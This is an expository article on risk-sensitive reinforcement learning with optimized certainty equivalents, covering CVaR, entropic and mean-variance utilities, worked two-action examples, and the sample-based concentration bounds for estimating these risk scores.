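# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with optimized certainty equivalents, and the difficulty of estimating risk from samples

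## What an optimized certainty equivalent is and how it changes the goal of learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. Each action brings a numerical reward, and the usual goal is to maximize the average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces this average with a score that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs) are a family of such scores. In economics, a certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a decision maker would accept in place of a gamble. OCEs are called "optimized" because their formula takes a maximum over a single number, b.

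An average does not show how much outcomes vary. A sure payment of 9 has the same average as a gamble that usually pays 10 but occasionally loses 90. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) lists medical treatment, finance and transport among the fields where that difference matters. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that people's choices between lotteries often do not follow the mean.

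### Agents, samples and two ways of counting mistakes

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. In each state the agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a random next state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state (and, in a task of fixed length, the step number), while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. An MDP with a single state is a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, or arms, whose reward distributions it does not know.

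Some tasks come in episodes of $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. Others run forever, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this quantity, called the effective horizon, replaces $H$.

The agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from samples. In the online setting it sees only the states to which its own actions lead, and it pays for its mistakes while learning. The natural measure there is regret, the total shortfall over K episodes between the best policy's value $V^*$ and the value of the policies $\pi_k$ that the agent played:

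$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^*-V^{\pi_k}\right).$$

If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

The other common setting gives the learner a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Mistakes in the simulator do no harm, so the learner is judged by its sample complexity, the number of samples that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Mortensen and Talebi distinguish between estimating the value of every state and action to within $\varepsilon$ and finding a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The two goals can require different numbers of samples. All of these definitions work when $V$ is any score of uncertain reward, not only the mean, and a risk-sensitive agent uses an OCE as that score.

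### The definition and where it came from

For a random reward X and a utility function u, the OCE is

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(X)=\sup_{b\in\mathbb{R}}\left\{\,b+\mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]\,\right\}.$$

The utility $u$ is concave and non-decreasing, with $u(0)=0$. Its slope at zero is 1 or, if $u$ has a kink there, 1 lies between the slopes on the two sides, so $u(t) \le t$ for every $t$. A utility has full domain if it is finite at every real number, but some utilities equal minus infinity for large enough losses.

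Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced this formula in 1986, in *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming*. They were studying optimisation under constraints with random parts, and they needed what they called a "new certainty equivalent" to build the dual of such a problem. By the time they returned to it two decades later, finance had developed axioms for measures of risk. In *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007) showed that the negative of an OCE satisfies the axioms of a convex risk measure and that several measures already in use were special cases.

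They interpret b economically, and Xu, Gao and He (2023) repeat the interpretation in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. A decision maker expects an uncertain income X and may consume part of it, b, immediately. The amount consumed now counts at face value, while the remainder, $X-b$, arrives later and counts only through u. The OCE is the value of the best split. b can exceed the income that eventually arrives, in which case $X-b$ is a shortfall and u determines how much it counts against the total. A negative b means putting money aside. Ben-Israel and Ben-Tal (1997), in *Duality and equilibrium prices in economics of uncertainty*, interpret the same expression as a minimum selling price for X.

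Several properties follow almost at once. OCEs are monotone: if Y pays at least as much as X in every outcome, then Y has at least as high an OCE, because u is non-decreasing and the comparison holds for each b separately. Adding a sure amount c to X raises the OCE by exactly c, since b can move up by c as well. (Plain expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, lacks this property in general, and it is not in units of reward either.) OCEs are also concave, so that a stake divided between two gambles never scores below the matching weighted average of their separate scores. And an OCE is never above the mean. The line $t$ lies on or above u, so for every b

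$$b+\mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]\;\le\; b+\mathbb{E}[X-b]=\mathbb{E}[X].$$

An OCE is also never below the worst possible outcome. If b is set to that outcome, $X-b$ is never negative, so neither is the expected utility. Every OCE therefore lies between the worst outcome and the mean, and u determines where. If one utility lies below another everywhere, its OCE is also lower, which Xu and colleagues suggest interpreting as greater risk aversion.

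Doubling every reward doubles some OCEs but not others, so, as Wang and colleagues note, an OCE need not be "coherent" in the sense used in finance theory. The effect of a risk parameter can therefore depend on the units of reward. The same setting may describe a mildly risk-averse agent when rewards are in euros and a strongly risk-averse one when they are in cents.

### Five utilities

Five choices of u cover most of the literature.

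| Score | Utility $u(t)$ | Best b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $t$ | any value |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\tau$ | $t/\tau$ for $t<0$, and 0 for $t\ge 0$ | the $\tau$-quantile of X |
| Entropic risk, $\beta>0$ | $(1-e^{-\beta t})/\beta$ | the entropic value itself |
| Mean-variance, $c>0$ | $t-ct^2$ up to $t=1/(2c)$, then constant at $1/(4c)$ | the mean of X, under a condition |
| Worst case | 0 for $t\ge 0$, and $-\infty$ for $t<0$ | the worst outcome |

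CVaR at level $\tau$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. It is not obvious that the formula produces this. With the CVaR utility the OCE becomes

$$\max_b\left\{\,b-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[(b-X)_+]\,\right\},$$

where $(y)_+$ is y if y is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose b rises by one small unit. The first term gains that unit. The second term loses $1/\tau$ units in every outcome where X falls short of b, so on average it loses $P(X\le b)/\tau$. Raising b therefore pays while $P(X\le b)$ is below $\tau$ and stops paying once it is above, which puts the best b at the $\tau$-quantile, the level that marks off the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. If the distribution has no jumps, then $P(X\le b)=\tau$ exactly at that point. The two terms in b cancel, and what remains is the average of X over the outcomes at or below b.

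This result, from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999), made CVaR practical to optimise. They minimised losses rather than maximising rewards, so their level of 0.95 corresponds to $\tau=0.05$. Before their paper, computing CVaR meant first finding the quantile, which is called value-at-risk in finance. Their formula gives the quantile as a by-product. They also proved that one joint optimisation can find both the best decision and the best b. When a finite set of samples replaces the true distribution, that optimisation is often a linear program. They tested the method on a portfolio of US shares, government bonds and small-company stocks.

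Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed, for simplicity, that the distribution has no jumps. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) compared several definitions meant to describe the same quantity and found that they agree for continuous distributions but can differ when the distribution has discontinuities. Rockafellar and Uryasev treated the general case in a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). This case is common in reinforcement learning because rewards are often discrete, and the OCE formula handles it without change.

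For entropic risk, setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta(X-b)}]=1$. Solving for b,

$$b=-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta X}].$$

At this b the expected utility is zero, so the OCE equals b. The OCE approaches the mean as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, and the worst outcome as $\beta$ grows. Mortensen and Talebi use a positive $\beta$ for a risk-averse agent, while Wang and colleagues write the same quantity with a negative $\beta$.

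Mean-variance takes a little more care. As long as $X-b$ never exceeds $1/(2c)$, the utility is a plain quadratic and the expression inside the supremum equals

$$\mathbb{E}[X]-c\,\mathrm{Var}(X)-c\,(\mathbb{E}[X]-b)^2,$$

which is largest at $b=\mathbb{E}[X]$ and then leaves mean minus c times variance. So the identity needs $X-\mathbb{E}[X]$ to stay at or below $1/(2c)$ in every outcome. Past that point a true quadratic would turn downwards and a larger reward would lower the utility, which is why the definition holds u constant from there on.

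When the condition fails, the OCE and mean minus $c$ times variance are different objectives. For example, a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing has mean 1 and variance 99. With $c=0.05$, mean minus $c$ times variance is $-3.95$, so an agent that followed this formula would pay to get rid of a ticket that cannot lose money. The OCE with the utility from the table is about 0.05, which is positive, as monotonicity requires. Mortensen and Talebi set $c=1/2$, which puts the limit at 1, but values in their discounted problem can range up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so "mean-variance" describes their objective exactly only for some distributions.

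The worst-case utility is the only utility in the table without full domain. Any b above the worst outcome risks a score of minus infinity, so the best b equals the worst outcome, and the rest of the distribution has no effect.

An optimized certainty equivalent can also combine the mean with CVaR. Wang and colleagues prove that a utility with slope $\kappa_1<1$ for gains and $\kappa_2>1$ for losses gives $\kappa_1$ times the mean plus $(1-\kappa_1)$ times CVaR at level $\tau=(1-\kappa_1)/(\kappa_2-\kappa_1)$. They suggest that this mixture may be more relevant in practice than CVaR alone. That seems right, since an agent that maximises only CVaR at 0.05 has no incentive to improve outcomes in the other 95 per cent of cases.

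### Two actions, worked by hand

Suppose a risky action pays 10 with probability 0.99 and $-90$ with probability 0.01, while a safe action always pays 8. Every OCE assigns the safe action a value of 8, because the OCE of a certain amount is that amount. The risky action has mean $0.99\times 10-0.01\times 90=9$ and variance $100^2\times 0.99\times 0.01=99$.

For CVaR at level 0.05, the worst twentieth of outcomes consists of the 1% chance of $-90$ and 4% out of the much larger chance of 10. Their average is $(0.01\times(-90)+0.04\times 10)/0.05=-10$. The consumption story gives the same number. The quantile is 10, so the agent consumes 10 at once. With probability 0.01 it is then 100 short, and each missing unit incurs a penalty of $1/\tau=20$. The expected penalty is $0.01\times 100\times 20=20$, which leaves $10-20=-10$. Definitions of CVaR differ when the distribution has a jump at the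 quantile, as it does here. Xu and colleagues list CVaR as the mean of X given that X is at or below its quantile. Since X never exceeds 10, that version would return 9, the ordinary mean, which ignores risk.

For entropic risk at $\beta=0.1$, the expectation of $e^{-0.1X}$ is $0.99\,e^{-1}+0.01\,e^{9}$, or about 81.4, nearly all of it from the second term. Its logarithm is about 4.4, so the score is about $-44$. For mean-variance at $c=0.05$, the score is $9-0.05\times 99=4.05$. The identity holds here because the best outcome is only 1 above the mean, well below the limit of 10.

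| Score | Risky action | Safe action | The risky action wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 8 | always |
| CVaR, $\tau=0.05$ | −10 | 8 | $\tau$ is above 0.5 |
| Entropic, $\beta=0.1$ | about −44 | 8 | $\beta$ is below about 0.013 |
| Mean-variance, $c=0.05$ | 4.05 | 8 | c is below about 0.010 |
| Worst case | −90 | 8 | never |

At these settings, only an agent that maximises the mean takes the risky action. But a sufficiently mild version of CVaR, entropic risk or mean-variance also favours the gamble, as the last column shows. The size of a parameter is hard to interpret until one has tried it on the rewards at hand.

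The gap between 4.05 and $-44$ arises because some utilities fall more steeply than others. For a shortfall of 100, the penalty is 600 under the mean-variance utility, 2,000 under the CVaR utility and roughly 220,000 under the entropic one. All three scores also depend on a single rare outcome, and an agent that has tried the risky action fifty times still has about a 60 per cent chance of never having seen it.

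### Risk of the whole run, or risk at every step

With one decision there is only one place to apply an OCE. With many decisions there are two. A static OCE applies once, to the total reward of the whole trajectory:

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_H).$$

A recursive OCE (other names are iterated, nested and dynamic) applies at every step, to the value of what comes next:

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u\big(r_1+\mathrm{OCE}_u(r_2+\mathrm{OCE}_u(r_3+\dots))\big).$$

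The two goals coincide for the mean and, as Xu and colleagues point out, for the entropic risk of an undiscounted total. They generally differ for other OCEs, and the gap can be large.

Suppose an agent takes the risky action from the example ten times, and we score the total reward with CVaR at 0.05. The total is 100, less 100 for every loss. About 9.6 per cent of runs contain a loss, and the worst 5 per cent of runs contain 1.09 losses on average, so the static score is about $-8.8$. The recursive score is $-100$. The last step is worth $-10$ on its own, and because adding a sure amount to a return changes its OCE by the same amount, each earlier step adds another $-10$. A run totals $-100$ or less only if it contains at least two losses, which happens about 0.4 per cent of the time.

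This fits the remark by Xu and colleagues that the recursive form tends to produce more conservative behaviour, since the agent accounts for risk at every step and in every state. An example with CVaR at level 0.5 shows that this does not always happen. A coin toss leads either to a sure 0 or to a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.8 and $-10$ with probability 0.2. Over whole runs, the worst half contains all of the losses, and the static score is $-2$. The recursive calculation first values the gamble at 2, which makes the sure 0 the worse branch, and then averages over that branch only. The result is 0, which does not reflect the possible loss of 10. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that recursive risk can be too cautious in some problems and too risky in others, and that its nested form makes the score harder to interpret.

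A static OCE controls the distribution of the final total, so it suits tasks where that total is what matters, such as a year-end balance. It may let the agent pass through dangerous states if the trajectory as a whole scores well, and Mortensen and Talebi observe that this might be unacceptable where safety is critical. A recursive OCE controls the outlook from each state in turn. Mortensen and Talebi, like Wang and colleagues, treat the choice between the two forms as a modelling decision.

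A technical drawback of this choice is that static OCEs are often time-inconsistent. A plan that is best at the outset may no longer be best when the agent re-evaluates the remaining steps halfway through. *Stochastic control of optimized certainty equivalents* (2020) treats this as a central difficulty of the problem in continuous time. The recursive form avoids it by construction and has its own Bellman equation, with an OCE in place of the expectation.

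The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. It holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whatever the agent has already earned. A static OCE does not split up this way because it applies u to the difference between the total reward and b. The best action in a state can therefore depend on the rewards collected on the way there, so values indexed by state alone are not enough unless the state also includes a running record of those rewards.

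## Estimating one risk value from independent samples

The simplest learning problem has one action, no states, and n independent draws $X_1,\dots,X_n$ of the reward. The agent wants the OCE of that reward. The usual method is the plug-in estimator, which computes the OCE of the observed draws as if each had probability $1/n$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{OCE}}_n=\max_{b}\left\{\,b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(X_i-b)\,\right\}.$$

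For CVaR at level $\tau$, the estimate is the average of the worst $\tau n$ draws, with a fractional weight on the last one if $\tau n$ is not a whole number. For entropic risk, it is $-\frac1\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{-\beta X_i}$. For mean-variance, it is the sample mean minus $c$ times the sample variance (computed by dividing by $n$), as long as no draw exceeds the sample mean by more than $1/(2c)$. For the worst-case utility, it is the smallest draw. However large $n$ is, some distributions have a disaster rare enough for the sample to miss.

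### The estimate is too high on average

For any fixed b, the expression in braces is an ordinary sample average, and its expectation is $b+\mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]$. The maximum is at least as large as the value at that b, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{OCE}}_n\big]\;\ge\; b+\mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]\quad\text{for every } b,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{OCE}}_n\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{OCE}_u(X).$$

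The plug-in estimator chooses the b that best fits the sample, including its random variation, and then scores that b on the same sample. As a result, the agent on average judges a gamble to be safer than it is. The ordinary mean does not have this problem because its score does not depend on b.

The average overstatement never grows with more data. Leaving out each of $n+1$ draws in turn gives $n+1$ samples of size $n$. The objective for the full sample is the average of the objectives for these smaller samples, so its maximum cannot exceed the average of their maxima. For mean-variance, the average overstatement is exactly $c\,\mathrm{Var}(X)/n$ whenever the condition on $1/(2c)$ holds, because the sample variance averages $(1-1/n)\mathrm{Var}(X)$.

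### Fifty draws of the risky action

Suppose the agent has tried the risky action from the earlier example fifty times. The action yields 10 with probability 0.99 and $-90$ otherwise, so the estimate depends only on how many times the agent has received $-90$. CVaR at 0.05 is estimated by averaging the worst 5% of the sample, which here is 2.5 draws. If the agent has received $-90$ once, the estimate is $(-90+1.5\times10)/2.5=-30$.

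| Disasters in 50 draws | Probability | CVaR, $\tau=0.05$ | Entropic, $\beta=0.1$ | Mean-variance, $c=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.605 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.306 | −30 | −51 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.076 | −70 | −58 | −13.2 |
| 3 or more | 0.014 | −90 | −62 or lower | −24.2 or lower |
| Average estimate | | −9.65 | −14.7 | 4.15 |
| True value | | −10 | −44 | 4.05 |

On average, the CVaR estimate overstates the true value of $-10$ by only 0.35, but its standard deviation is about 27. The closest estimates any one sample can give are 10 and $-30$, each 20 away from the true value. Subtracting 0.35 from every estimate would remove the average error, but an agent that computed 10 would still have an estimate 19.65 too high.

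The 0.35 comes from samples with three or more disasters. If the agent knew the true best b, which is 10, its estimate from a sample with k disasters would be $10-40k$, which averages exactly $-10$. The plug-in estimate is the same for up to two disasters. With three or more, disasters fill the whole worst twentieth of the sample, so the best b for the sample drops to $-90$ and the estimate stays at $-90$, whereas keeping b at 10 would give $-110$ or less.

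Estimates of entropic risk are much worse, averaging 29 too high. Because of the logarithm, a second disaster in a sample lowers the estimate only from $-51$ to $-58$, so the samples with disasters don't lower the average enough to offset the 60 per cent without any. For CVaR, the errors from the two kinds of sample nearly cancel.

In the most likely case, all three estimates equal 10, which is more than the safe action's 8. No formula applied to fifty rewards of 10 could give a different answer. To do better, the agent needs information from outside the sample, such as a lower bound on the reward.

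At $n=500$ the chance of seeing no disaster falls to 0.7 per cent. About 98 per cent of samples contain between one and ten disasters, which puts the CVaR estimate between 6 and $-30$. The standard deviation of the estimate is 8.9. The average entropic estimate is now $-42.6$, much closer to the true $-44$. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 takes about 40,000 draws for the CVaR estimate but only 99 for the ordinary mean. Each disaster moves the CVaR estimate $1/\tau=20$ times as far as it moves the mean, so the standard deviation is 20 times as large, and reducing it to the same level requires 400 times as many draws.

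### Range and variance

The factor $1/\tau$ suggests that the error of a CVaR estimate grows like $1/(\tau\sqrt n)$ as $\tau$ shrinks. For a bounded reward this is too gloomy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best b is known, so that the estimate is a plain average of the terms

$$Y_i=b-\tfrac1\tau\,(b-X_i)_+ .$$

Each term can vary over a range of up to $1/\tau$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, uses only this range and gives an error bound of order $1/(\tau\sqrt n)$. But the penalty $(b-X_i)_+/\tau$ is zero unless the draw falls below the $\tau$-quantile, which happens with probability at most $\tau$. Its mean square, and therefore the variance of $Y_i$, is at most $\tau\times(1/\tau)^2=1/\tau$, so the standard deviation of the average is at most $1/\sqrt{\tau n}$. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, gives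 an error bound of this same order, plus a term of order $1/(\tau n)$ that matters only when the sample contains few draws from the tail.

To guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence at $\tau=0.05$, the range argument requires about 74,000 draws and the variance argument about 15,000. At $\tau=0.01$, they require 1.8 million and 76,000. In the two-action example, rewards span 100 units, so the variance argument bounds the estimate's standard deviation at $447/\sqrt n$. The actual standard deviation is about $199/\sqrt n$, and it would be closer to the bound if the disaster probability were closer to $\tau$.

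The agent does not know the best b. This does not make underestimates harder to bound, because the plug-in estimate is never below the sample estimate at the true best b, so any limit on how far that estimate can fall too low also applies to the plug-in estimate. Overestimates, which make a gamble look safer than it is, are harder to control because the maximisation can select any b where the samples happen to give a high value.

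Most of this literature measures losses, for which a large CVaR is bad, so its results need a change of sign. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved separate bounds for optimistic and pessimistic errors. The bound for optimistic errors is tighter, of order $1/\sqrt{\tau n}$. The bound for pessimistic errors has a weaker $1/\tau$ dependence but applies to a broader class of convex risk measures. That would fit an argument that holds $b$ fixed, which works for any utility as long as $u(X-b)$ is bounded. According to *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020), Wang and Gao obtained the better dependence on $\tau$ in both directions in 2010.

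Brown's tighter bound assumes a continuous reward, which rules out the two-action example. Mhammedi and colleagues do without that assumption. They start from a second description of CVaR, as a mean under distorted probabilities. Let Z be the shortfall below the best possible reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The CVaR of Z is the largest mean obtainable by reweighting the outcomes, with weights that average 1 and never exceed $1/\tau$. Now take the weights that are worst under the true distribution and apply them to the sample. Their sample average is not exactly 1, but it is close, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{\tau n}$. These weights are thus almost permitted in the sample's own version of the problem, so the plug-in estimate of the shortfall cannot be much smaller than the sample mean they produce. That leaves only the error of an ordinary average to bound. If C is the true CVaR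 of Z and $\hat C$ its estimate, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

$$C-\hat C\;\le\;\max\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{12\,C\ln(1/\delta)}{5\tau n}},\ \tfrac{3\ln(1/\delta)}{\tau n}\right\}+C\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\tau n}}+\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3\tau n}\right).$$

C replaces the range of Z under the square root, which helps when the tail is mild. In the two-action example, C is 0.2. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound limits overestimation to about 51 reward units after 500 draws and about 10 after 5,000. The estimate's standard deviations are 8.9 and 2.8, so the bound is several times larger than the typical error, and at 500 draws it is too loose to be of much use.

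An interval with a worse rate can still be the better interval. The one from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) widens like $1/\tau$, yet Mhammedi and colleagues call its empirical performance very sharp. It also depends on only one end of the reward's range. The original paper named the wrong end, and *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this. In terms of rewards, the cautious side of the interval depends on the worst possible reward, not the best, so a large but rare reward does not widen it.

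Without a bound on the reward, the factor $1/\tau$ returns. Mhammedi and colleagues prove a version for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution, and there $\tau$ sits outside the square root. They conjecture that it can move inside. For heavier tails even the dependence on n gets worse. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) has an error bound proportional to

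$$\frac1\tau\left(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

where the losses have a bounded moment of order $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the variance is finite and the rate is the usual $1/\sqrt n$. At $\lambda=1/2$ the variance may be infinite, and halving the error takes eight times as many draws instead of four.

### Smooth utilities: the 2024 bounds

Most research on this problem has focused on CVaR. *Concentration Bounds for Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Estimation* (Ghosh, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2024) studies the plug-in estimator for OCEs defined by smooth utilities. Translated to rewards, its two main assumptions are that the slope of u falls at a rate of at least $\mu>0$ everywhere (strong concavity) and at most L (smoothness). The analysis also requires a technical condition that allows differentiation under the expectation.

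The proof first bounds the error in b. At the true best b, written $b^*$, the expected slope $\mathbb{E}[u'(X-b^*)]$ equals 1. At the sample's best value $\hat b$, the average of $u'(X_i-\hat b)$ equals 1. Because the slope changes at a rate of at least $\mu$, the two values of b cannot be far apart:

$$|\hat b-b^*|\;\le\;\frac1\mu\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u'(X_i-b^*)-1\right|.$$

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary average, so the mean square of $\hat b-b^*$ is of order $1/n$. Without strong concavity, the objective could be nearly flat over a wide interval around $b^*$, and $\hat b$ could fall anywhere in that interval.

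For the OCE itself, an error in b does little harm, because the objective is flat at its maximum. Ghosh and colleagues show that

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{OCE}}_n-\mathrm{OCE}\big|\;\le\;\frac{3L}{2}(\hat b-b^*)^2+\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u(X_i-b^*)-\mathbb{E}[u(X-b^*)]\right|.$$

The error in b affects the estimate only through its square. If a few moments are finite, the mean-squared error of the estimate is at most $\frac2n\mathrm{Var}(u(X-b^*))$ plus terms of order $1/n^2$ and smaller. The typical error therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as it does for a sample mean.

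If the reward is also sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{c_2\,n\,\varepsilon^2}{4(4C_1+\varepsilon)}\right)+2\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2 n\,\varepsilon}{24L^3\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $c_2$ depend on L, $\sigma$ and $b^*$. For small $\varepsilon$ the first exponent is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, as in a normal distribution. For large $\varepsilon$ it is only proportional to $\varepsilon$, so large errors are more likely than a normal tail would allow. A sharper proof could not remove this. A strongly concave utility falls at least as fast as a quadratic, so the estimate contains something like an average of squared rewards. A normal variable exceeds t with probability of about $e^{-t^2/2}$, so its square exceeds s with probability of about $e^{-s/2}$, which is an exponential tail.

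An agent cannot compute this bound while it learns, because $C_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the unknown $b^*$. This limits the bound's use for choosing among several risky actions, but it still helps in analysing a procedure with a fixed number of trials.

### Which utilities the assumptions exclude

Ghosh and colleagues list CVaR and entropic risk among their examples of OCEs, but their bounds cover neither, because neither utility is strongly concave or smooth. The CVaR utility consists of two straight lines, so it has no curvature away from zero, and its slope jumps at zero. The entropic utility has curvature $\beta e^{-\beta t}$, which tends to zero for large gains and to infinity for large losses.

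No non-decreasing utility can be strongly concave on the whole line, because a slope that keeps falling at a rate of at least $\mu$ eventually becomes negative. Assuming strong concavity therefore conflicts with the monotonicity that the definition of an OCE requires. It essentially leaves only mean-variance in its pure quadratic form, $t-ct^2$ for every $t$, where $\mu=L=2c$. This is the formula that gave a free lottery ticket a negative value. The monotone version, which is constant beyond $1/(2c)$, is not strongly concave.

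Bounded rewards avoid this problem, because the proof uses the curvature only at values that $X-b$ can reach. If rewards span a range $R$, the entropic utility has curvature between $\beta e^{-\beta R}$ and $\beta e^{\beta R}$ over those values, so the ratio $L/\mu$ is $e^{2\beta R}$. In the two-action example, this ratio is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, which makes the guarantee useless.

Ghosh and colleagues simulate only cases that the theory covers. With the quadratic utility at $c=1/2$ and normally distributed losses with mean 0.5 and variance 25, the true risk is $0.5+12.5=13$, and the average error over 1,000 repetitions shrinks quickly as n grows. They also simulate a portfolio of 25 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default. They give its true risk as about 3.285, which is the value for independent defaults. But the defaults in their model have weak common causes, which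 by a rough calculation add close to 0.09 to the risk, so an estimate that converged to 3.285 would be slightly too low.

### Updating the estimate one draw at a time

The plug-in estimator has to solve its maximisation again whenever a new draw arrives. Ghosh and colleagues also analyse a streaming method that adjusts b a little after each draw:

$$b_j=b_{j-1}+\gamma_j\big(1-u'(X_j-b_{j-1})\big).$$

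The bracket is a noisy estimate of the slope of the objective, so the updates move b towards the value that maximizes it. The step sizes $\gamma_j$ shrink like $j^{-a}$ with a between 0.5 and 1, and the method uses the average $\bar b$ of all the $b_j$ to reduce the noise. For the quadratic utility, the update is $b_j=b_{j-1}+2c\gamma_j(X_j-b_{j-1})$, so $b_j$ is a running estimate of the mean.

With the CVaR utility at $\tau=0.05$, the same rule raises b by $\gamma_j$ when the draw is above b and lowers it by $19\gamma_j$ when the draw is below. The two movements balance when 5 per cent of draws fall below b, which is when b is the 5 per cent quantile. The theorem does not cover this case because the utility has a kink.

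Under the curvature assumptions and a further assumption on how fast the curvature changes, the mean-squared error of $\bar b$ after $m$ draws is of order $1/m$, the same as for the plug-in method. The estimate of the OCE is $\bar b$ plus the average of $u(X_i-\bar b)$, and its expected error is of order $1/\sqrt m$. Because this average uses the final $\bar b$, the program generally has to store all the draws, which removes part of the advantage. For a quadratic utility, however, the running sums of $X_i$ and $X_i^2$ are enough.

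### Lipschitz utilities and the distance between distributions

CVaR needs a different condition. A utility is Lipschitz with constant G if its slope never exceeds G, and the CVaR utility satisfies this with $G=1/\tau$. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, built their bounds on this property. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the area between their cumulative distribution functions. It is also the largest difference in expectation that any function with slope at most 1 can produce. So for every b, replacing the true distribution by the sample changes $\mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]$ by at most $G\,W_1$. The maximum over b then changes by no more than that either:

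$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{OCE}}_n-\mathrm{OCE}\big|\;\le\;G\,W_1(\text{sample},\text{truth}).$$

This handles errors in both directions without estimating b, and it needs neither curvature nor a unique best b. The remaining step is to show that the sample is close to the true distribution. For sub-Gaussian rewards, Prashanth and Bhat obtain a Gaussian tail of the form $\exp(-cn\varepsilon^2)$. This does not contradict the exponential tail of Ghosh and colleagues, since a Lipschitz utility grows only linearly and never squares the reward. The same method handles heavier tails and other families of risk measures.

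This general bound can be loose for CVaR because $W_1$ adds up discrepancies over the whole distribution and the bound multiplies all of them by $1/\tau$, including those above the quantile, which CVaR ignores. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that, for bounded variables, an earlier version of this approach has a suboptimal dependence on the level. The explicit constants are also large. One of the bounds for sub-Gaussian rewards applies only to errors above $512\sigma/\sqrt n$, so it doesn't cover errors smaller than $\sigma$ until $n$ exceeds about 262,000.

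| Utility | Strongly concave | Smooth | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | no | yes | yes |
| CVaR | no | no | yes |
| Entropic | no | no | no |
| Mean-variance, pure quadratic | yes | yes | no |
| Mean-variance, constant beyond $1/(2c)$ | no | yes | no |

Entropic risk and the monotone version of mean-variance therefore fall outside both sets of bounds when rewards are unbounded.

### Unbounded rewards and the link to shortfall risk

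*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat, 2026) fills most of this gap. Ben-Tal and Teboulle worked out the properties of OCEs for bounded rewards. The 2026 paper shows that the main ones also hold for unbounded rewards if $\mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[u'(X-b)]$ are finite for every $b$ and an optimal $b$ exists.

They find that best b through another measure from finance, utility-based shortfall risk. This is the smallest amount of cash that an investor has to add to a position to bring its expected penalty down to a chosen limit. If the penalty function is the slope $u'$ and the limit is 1, the required cash is exactly $-b^*$. In terms of rewards,

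$$b^*=\max\{\,b:\ \mathbb{E}[u'(X-b)]\le 1\,\},\qquad \mathrm{OCE}_u(X)=b^*+\mathbb{E}[u(X-b^*)].$$

For entropic risk, for example, the condition becomes $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta(X-b)}]\le1$, which gives the formula derived earlier.

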